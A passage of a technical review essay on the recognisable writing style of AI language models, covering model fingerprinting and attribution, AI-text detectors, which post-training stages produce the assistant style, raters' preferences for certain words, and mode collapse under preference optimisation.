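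Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participants' unassisted writing, as measured by a style embedding, and slightly less than that away from typical model text. The drafts also moved closer to the editor's own style than to other people's, so the participants weren't just making them sound generically human. Some participants removed em dashes or added contractions. Others made changes particular to them, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable", and apparent typos also made the texts more recognisably theirs.

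But the edited drafts were still closer to model text than to the participants' own writing, by 1.4 standard deviations. Each person's edited drafts also resembled other people's edited drafts more than that person's unassisted writing. The participants apparently didn't notice, since they rated the edited drafts just as true to their style as their unassisted writing. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to work this way in future when style matters.

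The size of the gap is uncertain. Each participant's unassisted samples came from different tasks than the drafts, and a person may write wedding vows and apology letters in different styles. The participants also used invented details and had no real recipient, so they had less reason to keep editing. Still, the direction of the gap is consistent with the results on word counts. People can notice and delete an em dash or a flowery phrase, but they are unlikely to notice that a draft uses "the" slightly too rarely.

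### Plot and narration

Line edits also leave a text's structure unchanged, and in fiction the structure is itself distinctive. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 human-written short stories from published books and used a model to infer a writing prompt from each. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from the same prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about each of the 61,608 stories, which averaged almost 5,000 words. The questions included how often the narrative jumps in time and whether the hero's own choices resolve the plot.

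The researchers dropped every question about style, which left the main classifier with 257 of the answers. It separated human stories from AI stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. (F1 combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Macro-F1 is the average across classes.) When it had to identify each story's source as human or one of the five models, it scored 68.4%, compared with about 17% for guessing.

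The narrator spelled out the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. 79% of the AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones, and 81% conveyed emotion through bodily sensations, compared with 38%. For example, a model tends to describe a tight chest and a cold sweat where a person might write that a character was afraid. The models also differed from one another. GPT-5.4 used gossip to advance the plot in 64% of its stories, more than any other source, and events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any other source's. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi were hard to tell apart.

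Some of this may come from the design. A prompt inferred from a finished story can hardly mention every subplot, so the models started with a simpler plot than the human author had. The 39 questions about style gave a lower score on the six-way task, 60.4%, but they were rather coarse. A classifier using 144 conventional style measurements taken directly from the text scored 99.6%, so these results don't show that plot identifies a model better than style does.

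Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and other typical flaws in 278 of its own stories. The plot-based classifier's score on these stories dropped only from 95.5% to 93.9%, as expected, since the edits replaced phrases and left the events alone. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* includes a stricter test, with 50 stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Without any training for the task, Claude Fable 5.2 judged the prose human in all 50 cases and the ideas to be an AI's in 98%. Other models did this less well, with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and only 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. The stories contained none of a model's sentences, so Fable must have recognised the choice of events and themes.

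### Changing tells, recognisable laboratories

Individual habits come and go between versions, the best-known being the em dash. The blog post *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* notes that GPT-3.5 didn't use them. They were very common by GPT-4.1. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared twelve models told to avoid markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullets and bold type. Headings and bullets nearly disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, while Meta's Llama models used none. Some models kept using em dashes even when specifically told not to.

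In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would finally respect requests to avoid em dashes, according to Aspinall in *The Em Dash*, an episode of the podcast *99% Invisible*. Russell and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer of them. Another blog post, *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, reports that OpenAI's models traditionally put no spaces around the dash, but that in a small test GPT-5.5 seemed to pick a spacing convention at random for each message and stick to it, as Claude Opus did. The post concludes that dashes alone can't identify most models. A detector that relied on them would have missed GPT-3.5, caught GPT-4.1 and probably begun to fail again with GPT-5.4.

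Yet a model's laboratory remains easy to recognise. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* tested this with short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, which 11 laboratories released between September 2024 and October 2026. Current models read each text and tried to name the model that wrote it, without a list of candidates, examples or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so for about 98%.

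Opus identified the laboratory just as accurately for texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out after it. It can't have learned from examples of their writing, so something in each laboratory's style must carry over from one version to the next. Opus was worse at identifying the exact model. It named the right one for about half the texts by the three oldest models and for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead.

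The models' explanations suggest which traits survive editing. The models described GPT as hedging its claims and relying on aphorisms, Claude as treating opposing views charitably and ending quietly, and Gemini as piling up adjectives and clichés. These explanations may not match what actually determined the models' answers, but three models from two laboratories gave largely the same descriptions.

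The 98% is the share of texts by the three big laboratories that the models labelled correctly, not the share of "Claude" verdicts that were right. On texts by the other eight laboratories, Fable was right only 35% of the time and Opus 20%, and many of their wrong answers named one of the big three. Another current model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right on only 59% of the big three's texts, mostly because it tended to answer OpenAI or Anthropic whatever the text.

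Fable recognised 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 77% of those by its successor, K2.6. But the three strongest models each attributed at least 89% of the texts by the next version, K3, to Claude. They found Claude's dry wit and its habit of putting spaces around dashes far more often in K3's writing than in that of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, which would explain the resemblance. If so, a model's style can be better evidence of whose text it learned from than of who built it.

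### How far the fingerprint reaches, and where it comes from

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* found that models were much easier to identify from open-ended writing than from editing or summarising. In one test, it trained the eight-way classifier on three sets of prompts and tried it on a fourth. The classifier was right 95% of the time on arguments and advice and 88% on creative writing, but only 36% when the models had to rewrite a given text and 39% when they had to combine several sources. When the task fixes most of the content, a model makes fewer choices that could identify it.

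Similarly, a model's fingerprint evidently carries over only in part between languages, and most of its grammatical habits do not. Classifiers trained and tested within Chinese or Persian worked broadly as they did in English. But a classifier trained on English answers was only 39% accurate on Chinese ones, and its grammar and vocabulary statistics alone were almost useless, at 17% accuracy.

Attribution can also understate how much of a model's writing a habit affects, because it measures only how models differ from one another. If all eight models used participial clauses at five times the human rate, that habit would affect nearly everything they wrote but wouldn't help tell them apart. Reinhart and colleagues' comparisons with human writing detect such shared habits.

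These results don't show which stage of training produced the fingerprint, but training on another model's answers can produce one. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma. A classifier could then tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, although their pretraining was identical. Fine-tuning can also make different models harder to tell apart. When the researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

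These experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can create a fingerprint and hide most of an earlier one. They don't show that fine-tuning is the main source of fingerprints in commercial models, which also go through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Pretraining also leaves traces, since Sun and colleagues could identify four base models with 87.3% accuracy. A laboratory may reuse its web data, example answers, instructions to raters and reward models from one version to the next. Any of these could explain why Opus recognised the maker of a model that didn't exist when Opus was released.

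## Which stage of training produces the style?

Most of the style that readers and detectors recognise in assistant models appears during post-training. When a base model and its tuned version continue the same human-written opening, AI-text detectors flag nearly all of the tuned version's text and little of the base model's. SFT and preference optimisation both seem to contribute. RLVR added little in the one model family where researchers have tracked style closely across stages. It is much less clear which training data are responsible.

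### One opening, two continuations

When a base model and its tuned version continue the same opening, as in Reinhart and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3, a consistent difference between the continuations should come from post-training or from how the researchers prompted the two models. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, using eight tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They took 100 openings of roughly 75 to 100 tokens from each of five kinds of text, and discarded continuations more than 20% longer or shorter than the human original.

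Their first measure is word-for-word overlap with a corpus of about 600 billion tokens, most of it written before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the corpus, then averaged the lengths. If a five-word text occurs in full in the corpus, the runs are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 words long, so the average is 3. Text built from familiar phrases scores higher than text that combines words in unusual ways.

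| Kind of text | Human | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Creative fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

In every row, overlap is highest in human text, lower in base models' text and lowest in tuned models' text. Counting only runs of ten words or more gives the same order. In news articles, such runs cover 55% of the words in the human text, 25% in the base models' text and 12% in the tuned models' text.

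In all five rows, though, the difference between human and base scores is larger than the difference between base and tuned scores. This is probably partly because the corpus includes collections that the human texts came from, which would inflate the human scores. Comparing base and tuned models avoids that problem but doesn't isolate style either, because a base model that memorised a news article during pretraining may reproduce parts of it when given the opening. This would raise its overlap whatever its usual style.

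Detectors showed a much sharper contrast between tuned and base models. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models', and GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Only Fast-DetectGPT failed to flag tuned models more often, and it also had a high rate of false alarms on human text. Before running the detectors, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help screen out broken base-model text, such as endless repetition. They intended this to make the test harder to pass, but it could have widened the gap instead, since a detector might well have flagged the repetitive texts.

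### What a low detection rate means for a base model

The 9.2% rate may reflect what Pangram was trained to detect rather than a close resemblance between base-model and human writing. Developers of commercial detectors want to catch text that people pass off as their own, and nearly all of that comes from tuned models, so base-model text is presumably rare in the detectors' training data. A classifier trained to recognise the assistant style would score base-model text as human because the text lacks that style, however odd it is in other ways.

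Anand and colleagues ranked the detectors by how well each separated tuned models' text from human text. Pangram came first with 98% accuracy and GPTZero second with 91%. The best detectors also showed the largest gap between base and tuned models, which Anand and colleagues took as further support. But a detector ranks high by responding strongly to whatever is distinctive about tuned models, so it would probably show a large gap whether or not base models wrote like people. Ranking the detectors by how well they separate base-model text from human text would be more informative, and the order might be quite different.

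Base-model text has recognisable habits, since the classifiers that Reinhart and colleagues and Sun and colleagues trained on examples could detect them. Pangram apparently misses most of them.

This undermines the idea that base models write like people much more than the idea that post-training changes style. A detector that flags 98.5% of one set of texts and 9.2% of another has found a real difference between them, whatever it was trained on, but it can't show which set is further from human writing. Counts of grammatical features can show this, because they don't depend on a classifier's training. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 used these features at rates much closer to human ones than the tuned versions did.

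### Prompts and chat templates

The two models in each of Anand and colleagues' pairs received slightly different prompts. The base model received the opening as plain text, preceded in some genres by a line such as "The following is a short story." The tuned model received a request inside its chat template, the set of markers that show whose turn it is. The request described the text to write and gave the first 50 tokens of the opening to begin with. For news, the description was the journalist's own summary, so the tuned model had the gist of the whole article, while the base model had only its first lines.

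As a control, the researchers gave three tuned models the same plain text as their base versions. The tuned models' detection rates were still higher, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The average gap was 57 points, compared with 89 for Pangram in the main experiment. If these three models are typical, the prompt format accounts for roughly a third of the gap, and perhaps much more for Qwen.

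However, plain text is an unnatural input for a tuned model, and Anand and colleagues found that it made the writing considerably worse. A detector might miss bad writing for reasons that have little to do with style, in which case the control understates the effect of post-training. Either way, a large difference remains when the prompts are identical.

### From SFT to DPO to RLVR

Anand and colleagues also looked for the stage at which the style arises, using versions of Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B saved after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage (RLVR). They removed a single direction from each version's internal activations and measured the drop in Pangram's detection rate. For Tulu, the drop averaged 43 points after SFT, but only 3 after DPO and 6 after RLVR. They conclude that this removable part of the style is generally strongest after SFT.

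OLMo doesn't fit that conclusion. Removing the direction raised detection by an average of 5 points after SFT but lowered it by 5 and 6 points after the two later stages. The change in detection is also a poor measure of how much each stage adds to the style. Pangram still flagged 99% of the finished Tulu model's ordinary output, so the style had become harder to remove this way rather than weaker, perhaps because later training strengthened it or spread it over more directions. Comparing the ordinary detection rates at each stage would be more direct, but it can't show what DPO adds if the rate is already close to 100% after SFT.

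In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used measures with no such ceiling. They had four versions of OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) continue 3,353 human short stories, cut off between 40% and 90% of the way through. Most stories came from *The New Yorker*, with 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a public website. The prompt for the three tuned versions asked for the same tone, style and narrative voice as the original, so the experiment also tested their ability to imitate.

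To measure how evenly a story moves between topics, the researchers embedded each sentence by meaning and computed its distance from the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. This ratio is low when a story moves on by about the same amount with every sentence, and high when it stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another. The researchers also used a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence, and a style embedding to measure how far each version's sentences were from the human ones. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

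| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Topic shifts become more uniform after SFT and again after DPO, then stop changing. RLVR makes little difference in any row, as expected, because its reward doesn't depend on style.

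Post-training mutes some emotions but leaves others alone. SFT reduced the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 79% to 37%, close to the human 41%, and DPO then reduced it to 22%. Sadness and fear, however, ended slightly above human levels. Li and colleagues write that the final model ended up further from human writing than the base model was, in the opposite direction. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only by a small margin. On conflict, the base model was 27 points above the human level and the final model was 12 points below it.

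The base column is also the least reliable. The base model's continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors, which suggests that many were not well-formed prose. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely. This probably degrades a base model's text more than a post-trained model's, because the base model's probabilities are more spread out to begin with.

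The prompts differed here as well, since the base model received only the story so far. In a control, the researchers added the instruction to the base model's input as ordinary text. For *The New Yorker*, this alone reduced the variation in style between stories from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7, and SFT reduced it slightly further, to 0.5. But the instruction made topic shifts slightly less even, so it can't explain why they were more even after SFT. The instruction had little effect on either measure for the other two sources.

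The versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR all received the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain differences among them, and comparing them shows a clear effect of DPO. Separating the effect of the prompt from that of SFT would require giving both kinds of prompt to both the base and the SFT model. Anand and colleagues tested one of the missing combinations in their control, and Li and colleagues tested the other in theirs, but with different models and measures.

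### Different stories, one style

The human stories from the three sources differed considerably in style, with a largest distance between any two sources of 0.61. For the final model's continuations, the largest distance was 0.01, about 98% lower, even though the prompt asked the model to keep each story's style. This is a comparison between people and a finished model, so it doesn't by itself show that post-training is responsible, since a base model might also write every story in much the same way.

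The other measures suggest that it doesn't. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity varied across the three sources by 18 points in the human text and 46 points in the base model's. That range shrank to 12 points after SFT and 4 after DPO. For the unevenness of topic shifts, the range was 0.012 in the human text, 0.017 in the base model's, 0.015 after SFT and 0.004 after DPO. On both measures, the base model's writing varied more with the source than the human text did, and on the second, nearly all of the convergence came with DPO.

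The stories converged on a style close to that of amateur fiction. Between the base model and the final model, the distance from the human style fell from 0.09 to 0.02 for the workshop stories but roughly doubled for *The New Yorker*. Researchers who used only workshop stories would have concluded that post-training makes a model's style more human. Whether tuned models seem to write better or worse than base models therefore depends partly on whose writing is the standard.

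Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In all three families and for all three sources, the tuned version's writing had less conflict, surprise and curiosity and shifted topic more evenly, although the difference in topic shifts was sometimes tiny for Gemma. Changes in style were less consistent. These comparisons extend the overall result to other developers' models, but they can't show which training stage caused it.

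### The case against post-training

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that post-training neither creates the recognisable AI style nor makes it worse. The paper tracks 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divides each feature's rate in a model's output by its rate in a large sample of human text. Mahapatra attributes the high ratios mainly to the contexts in which people use models. Users mostly ask for explanations, which contain more headings and lists than a corpus that also includes fiction and forum posts, so a model could reproduce explanatory writing perfectly and still have a very high ratio for headings. Such features also reinforce themselves. For example, one numbered item makes another more likely.

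This is a fair objection to any comparison between a model's answers and a whole corpus. It is weaker against studies with matched openings, where the base model, the tuned model and the human author all write in the same genre. A chat template is itself a context and might push a model towards explanation even when the request is for a story, but Anand and colleagues still found gaps of 31 to 90 points without one.

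Mahapatra's direct evidence comes from comparing four base models with their tuned versions. The table gives the average ratio across the features, where 1 would match the human text.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

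In three of the four pairs, the average divergence from human text more than doubled with tuning. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes from this that tuning doesn't increase the divergence. But the p-values mean only that chance could have produced differences this large, given how much the features vary. The test couldn't distinguish even a thirteenfold increase from chance, so it is too insensitive to show that two models are the same. That would require ruling out all but small differences, and four pairs with 24 very uneven features are too little data to do so.

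The averages also depend heavily on single features. The tuned OLMo model used headings at about 2,100 times the human rate, which accounts for more than 80% of its average if all 24 features count equally. In the only pair whose average fell after tuning, a single feature inflated the base model's average instead. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the human rate, which accounts for about 60% of its average. Without the most extreme feature of each version, this pair's average rises after tuning, from about 5 to about 7. Comparing the logarithms of the ratios, feature by feature, would have kept a few rare phrases from dominating the result.

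Still, a base model used "delve into" very often, so some of the assistant vocabulary may already be present before post-training, possibly because the web pages used for pretraining include text by earlier assistants. Mahapatra's data are compatible with the smaller claim that pretraining and context both contribute to the style and post-training usually adds to it.

### Markdown and the em dash

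If post-training produces most of the style, something in its data or rewards must favour that style. Each cause proposed so far concerns only a small part of the style, and none explains the participial clauses and nominalisations.

*The Last Fingerprint* traces models' use of the em dash to markdown. Much of the web text used for pretraining comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where people write in markdown and use various kinds of dashes to separate items and sections. On this account, models learn to mark boundaries with dashes, and post-training strengthens the habit because raters like text that looks well organised. Models can keep using the em dash when told to avoid markdown because it is also ordinary punctuation.

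The one base model in the study offers little support for the paper's account. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes and 28 pieces of markdown formatting in 8,186 words. The tuned version produced no em dashes and five pieces of formatting in a slightly longer sample. Post-training therefore reduced both in the only pair tested, although four dashes are too few to show much of a habit. The paper also concedes that its account is hard to test, because it can explain frequent dashes as amplification by post-training and rare ones as suppression.

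The differences between developers are more informative. With no restriction on format, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 3.5 and the tuned Llama models used none, while eight published human essays averaged 3.2. These companies presumably pretrain on broadly similar web text, so such large differences more likely come from post-training choices. The comparison doesn't show why some of those choices favoured the dash.

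### Raters' taste in words

Preference optimisation could produce a style if raters even slightly prefer certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this in two steps in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base version, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. Of the 814 words that the tuned version used significantly more often than the base version, 813 were also more frequent in its text than in the human abstracts.

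They then generated many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of these words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, since AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, and asked them which version they preferred. Excluding inattentive participants and implausibly fast answers left 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

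That is a tiny preference, but optimisation can magnify it. The objective described earlier, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

On the logistic curve that reward models use, a win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the preferred version over the other by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is about 120. Real training only approximates this solution, and a reward model might not learn such a slight preference accurately. But the calculation shows that a model can end up overusing a word even if raters only slightly prefer it.

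The experiment leaves much unresolved. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the two versions in a pair may have differed in other ways that raters noticed. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word whose use rose most in Llama, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had the same difficulty with "delve" and was inconclusive. Some participants probably now recognise such words as signs of AI and mark them down, so it may be too late to measure what raters thought of them before ChatGPT.

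The comparison of the two Llama versions also doesn't single out preference optimisation, because the tuned version had gone through SFT too. Juzek and Ward argue that nothing is known to link SFT to overused words. But SFT is a plausible cause, since Sun and colleagues found that SFT on another model's answers was enough to create a new fingerprint. If the example answers come from an assistant that already overuses "underscore", a model that imitates them will learn to overuse it too.

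### Lighthouses

The most detailed attempt to trace a habit back to its data is a study of fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI for 20,000 stories, using prompts no more specific than "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51% of them and the name "Elias" in 26%. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels.

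The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so the researchers could look for the source. The words are rare in the pretraining data, even in fiction. They are more common in the stories used for post-training, but still far less common than in the output:

| Stage | Stories in the data | With at least one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
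| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The shares point towards preference data and reinforcement learning, while the counts point towards SFT, which supplied about 70% of the stories with these words. Neither comes near 88%, so the model isn't simply reproducing the proportions in its training data. A direct test would be to give the same prompts to the versions of OLMo saved after each stage and count the lighthouses, but Hamilton and Mimno sampled only a finished model.

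They suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, leaving the harmless remainder. The prompts may also matter. Most of the SFT stories come from real users' conversations with a chatbot, and many are fan fiction about characters the users requested. Stories about Elias could be far more common than 3% among answers to requests that name no character or setting. However, Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, so a lack of detail in the request is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

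## Is a recognisable style the same thing as lost diversity?

A recognisable style and lost diversity are different things. A model's style is recognisable when its outputs differ consistently from other writing, even if they also vary widely among themselves. Diversity is lost through mode collapse, when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers. Post-training tends to cause both, which makes them easy to confuse. However, asking a model for several answers at once can restore much of the lost variety, while the prose stays recognisably a model's.

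### Shift and spread

Suppose that people's stories written from the same prompt average between 10 and 22 words per sentence. Model A's stories average between 20 and 32. They vary as much as people's do, but most fall outside the human range, so model A has a fingerprint without mode collapse. Model B's stories always average between 15 and 17. Any one of them could be a person's, and the narrow range is visible only across many stories, so model B has mode collapse but hardly any fingerprint.

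Someone who knew model B's habit could still use it as some evidence of who wrote a story. If the averages are spread evenly over these ranges, model B is six times as likely as a randomly chosen person to write a story averaging 16 words per sentence. Narrowing therefore makes a model somewhat easier to identify, but a shift in style need not make it less varied.

Some habits both make a model recognisable and reduce the diversity of its writing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that each model overuses certain character names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma and Elias for several others. Such a name is a clue to which model wrote a story, and its repetition across many stories is a sign that diversity has collapsed.

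Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to the same input and across answers to different inputs, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) recount in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The first effect is usually called mode collapse. The second makes answers to unrelated questions resemble each other, which is much closer to having a recognisable style.

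### How a taste for familiar text narrows a model

Preference optimisation can reduce a model's spread even if raters have no opinion about variety. For a single prompt $x$, let $J(\pi)$ be the objective described earlier, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Its solution, written out in full, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

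where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into $J(\pi)$:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add an assumption about the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process, so raters may give an answer a higher score just because it is typical. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under the base model, which they take as $\pi_{ref}$, and split the reward into two parts:

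$$r(x,y) = r_{true}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x).$$

Here $r_{true}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{true}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Two people who each asked for a joke would hear the same one 38% of the time before this training and 64% of the time afterwards, although no joke became better or worse.

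Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

That is good evidence that the bias exists, but little evidence of how strong it is in training. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If ratings and rewards had the same scale, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the per-token average would equal about 0.003 on the whole log-probability of a 200-token answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would then be only about 1.03, compared with 6.7 for a one-token answer such as a number. Typicality bias could therefore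 narrow short answers a great deal and whole stories much less. Some typical answers may also have been rated higher because they were clearer, which a correctness rating doesn't capture.

Collapse can also occur without biased raters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself often has a concentrated distribution as its target, for example when the KL penalty is weak. In the solution above, a small $\beta$ turns even a slight difference in reward into a large difference in odds, as in the calculation for Juzek and Ward's raters. If two answers earn equal rewards, training doesn't change the odds between them, so a correct but rare answer stays rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising expected reward,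 with the KL penalty only counteracting it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same solution, arguing that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer that had some probability before training still has some afterwards. The answers do keep some probability, but this is a very weak guarantee. With an exponent of 20, the most common of the three jokes would have a probability above 99.99%, and the other two would still be possible.

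Typicality bias explains the smaller spread of answers much better than it explains the assistant style. Suppose a base model uses a participial clause at 10% of the places where one would fit. If each choice were a separate answer, raising the probabilities to the power of 3 would lower that share to about 0.1%, because it favours whatever was already most common. Yet tuned models use these clauses several times as often as their base versions do. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real training works on whole answers, but something else must have favoured the clauses. It could be the example answers used in SFT, or another rater preference, similar to the slight preference for overused words that Juzek and Ward found.

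### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models lose at each stage of post-training. Three lines of models start from the same base. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly and learns from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning.

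The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. They removed the reasoning traces, computed semantic embeddings of the final answers, and measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
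|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the data. Answers from only two teachers resemble each other, so a model that imitates them loses most of its variety at once, and DPO has little left to remove. This is plausible, but the lines differ in other ways. Instruct's SFT started from a Think model that had already been through SFT, so the 38% is the net result of two rounds. The second round restored about 40% of what the first had removed, which shows that SFT can also make a model more varied.

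The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety without a KL penalty to hold them near it, but this may not show how to avoid collapse, because they also improved much less. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their reward had nothing to do with stories, so they probably kept the base model's variety in stories because training barely changed how they wrote them.

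Think's answers to story prompts became more alike in meaning even as their wording became more varied. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of how many different word sequences they contained rose from 0.23 to 0.80. So a tuned model may tell nearly the same story 16 times in different words. The rise in varied wording may be partly an artefact, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, where base models often repeat themselves. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Even so, the result counts against treating collapse as a matter of stock phrases. If collapse and fingerprint were the same thing, more varied wording should have come with more varied answers.

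Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) find in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that tuning usually makes a model's next token more predictable but nearly triples the correlation between the remaining uncertainty and differences in meaning. This is compatible with lost diversity, since a correlation can become stronger while overall variety falls. They also warn that tuned models write longer answers, which distorts many measures of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this and found that length didn't explain their ranking of the models.

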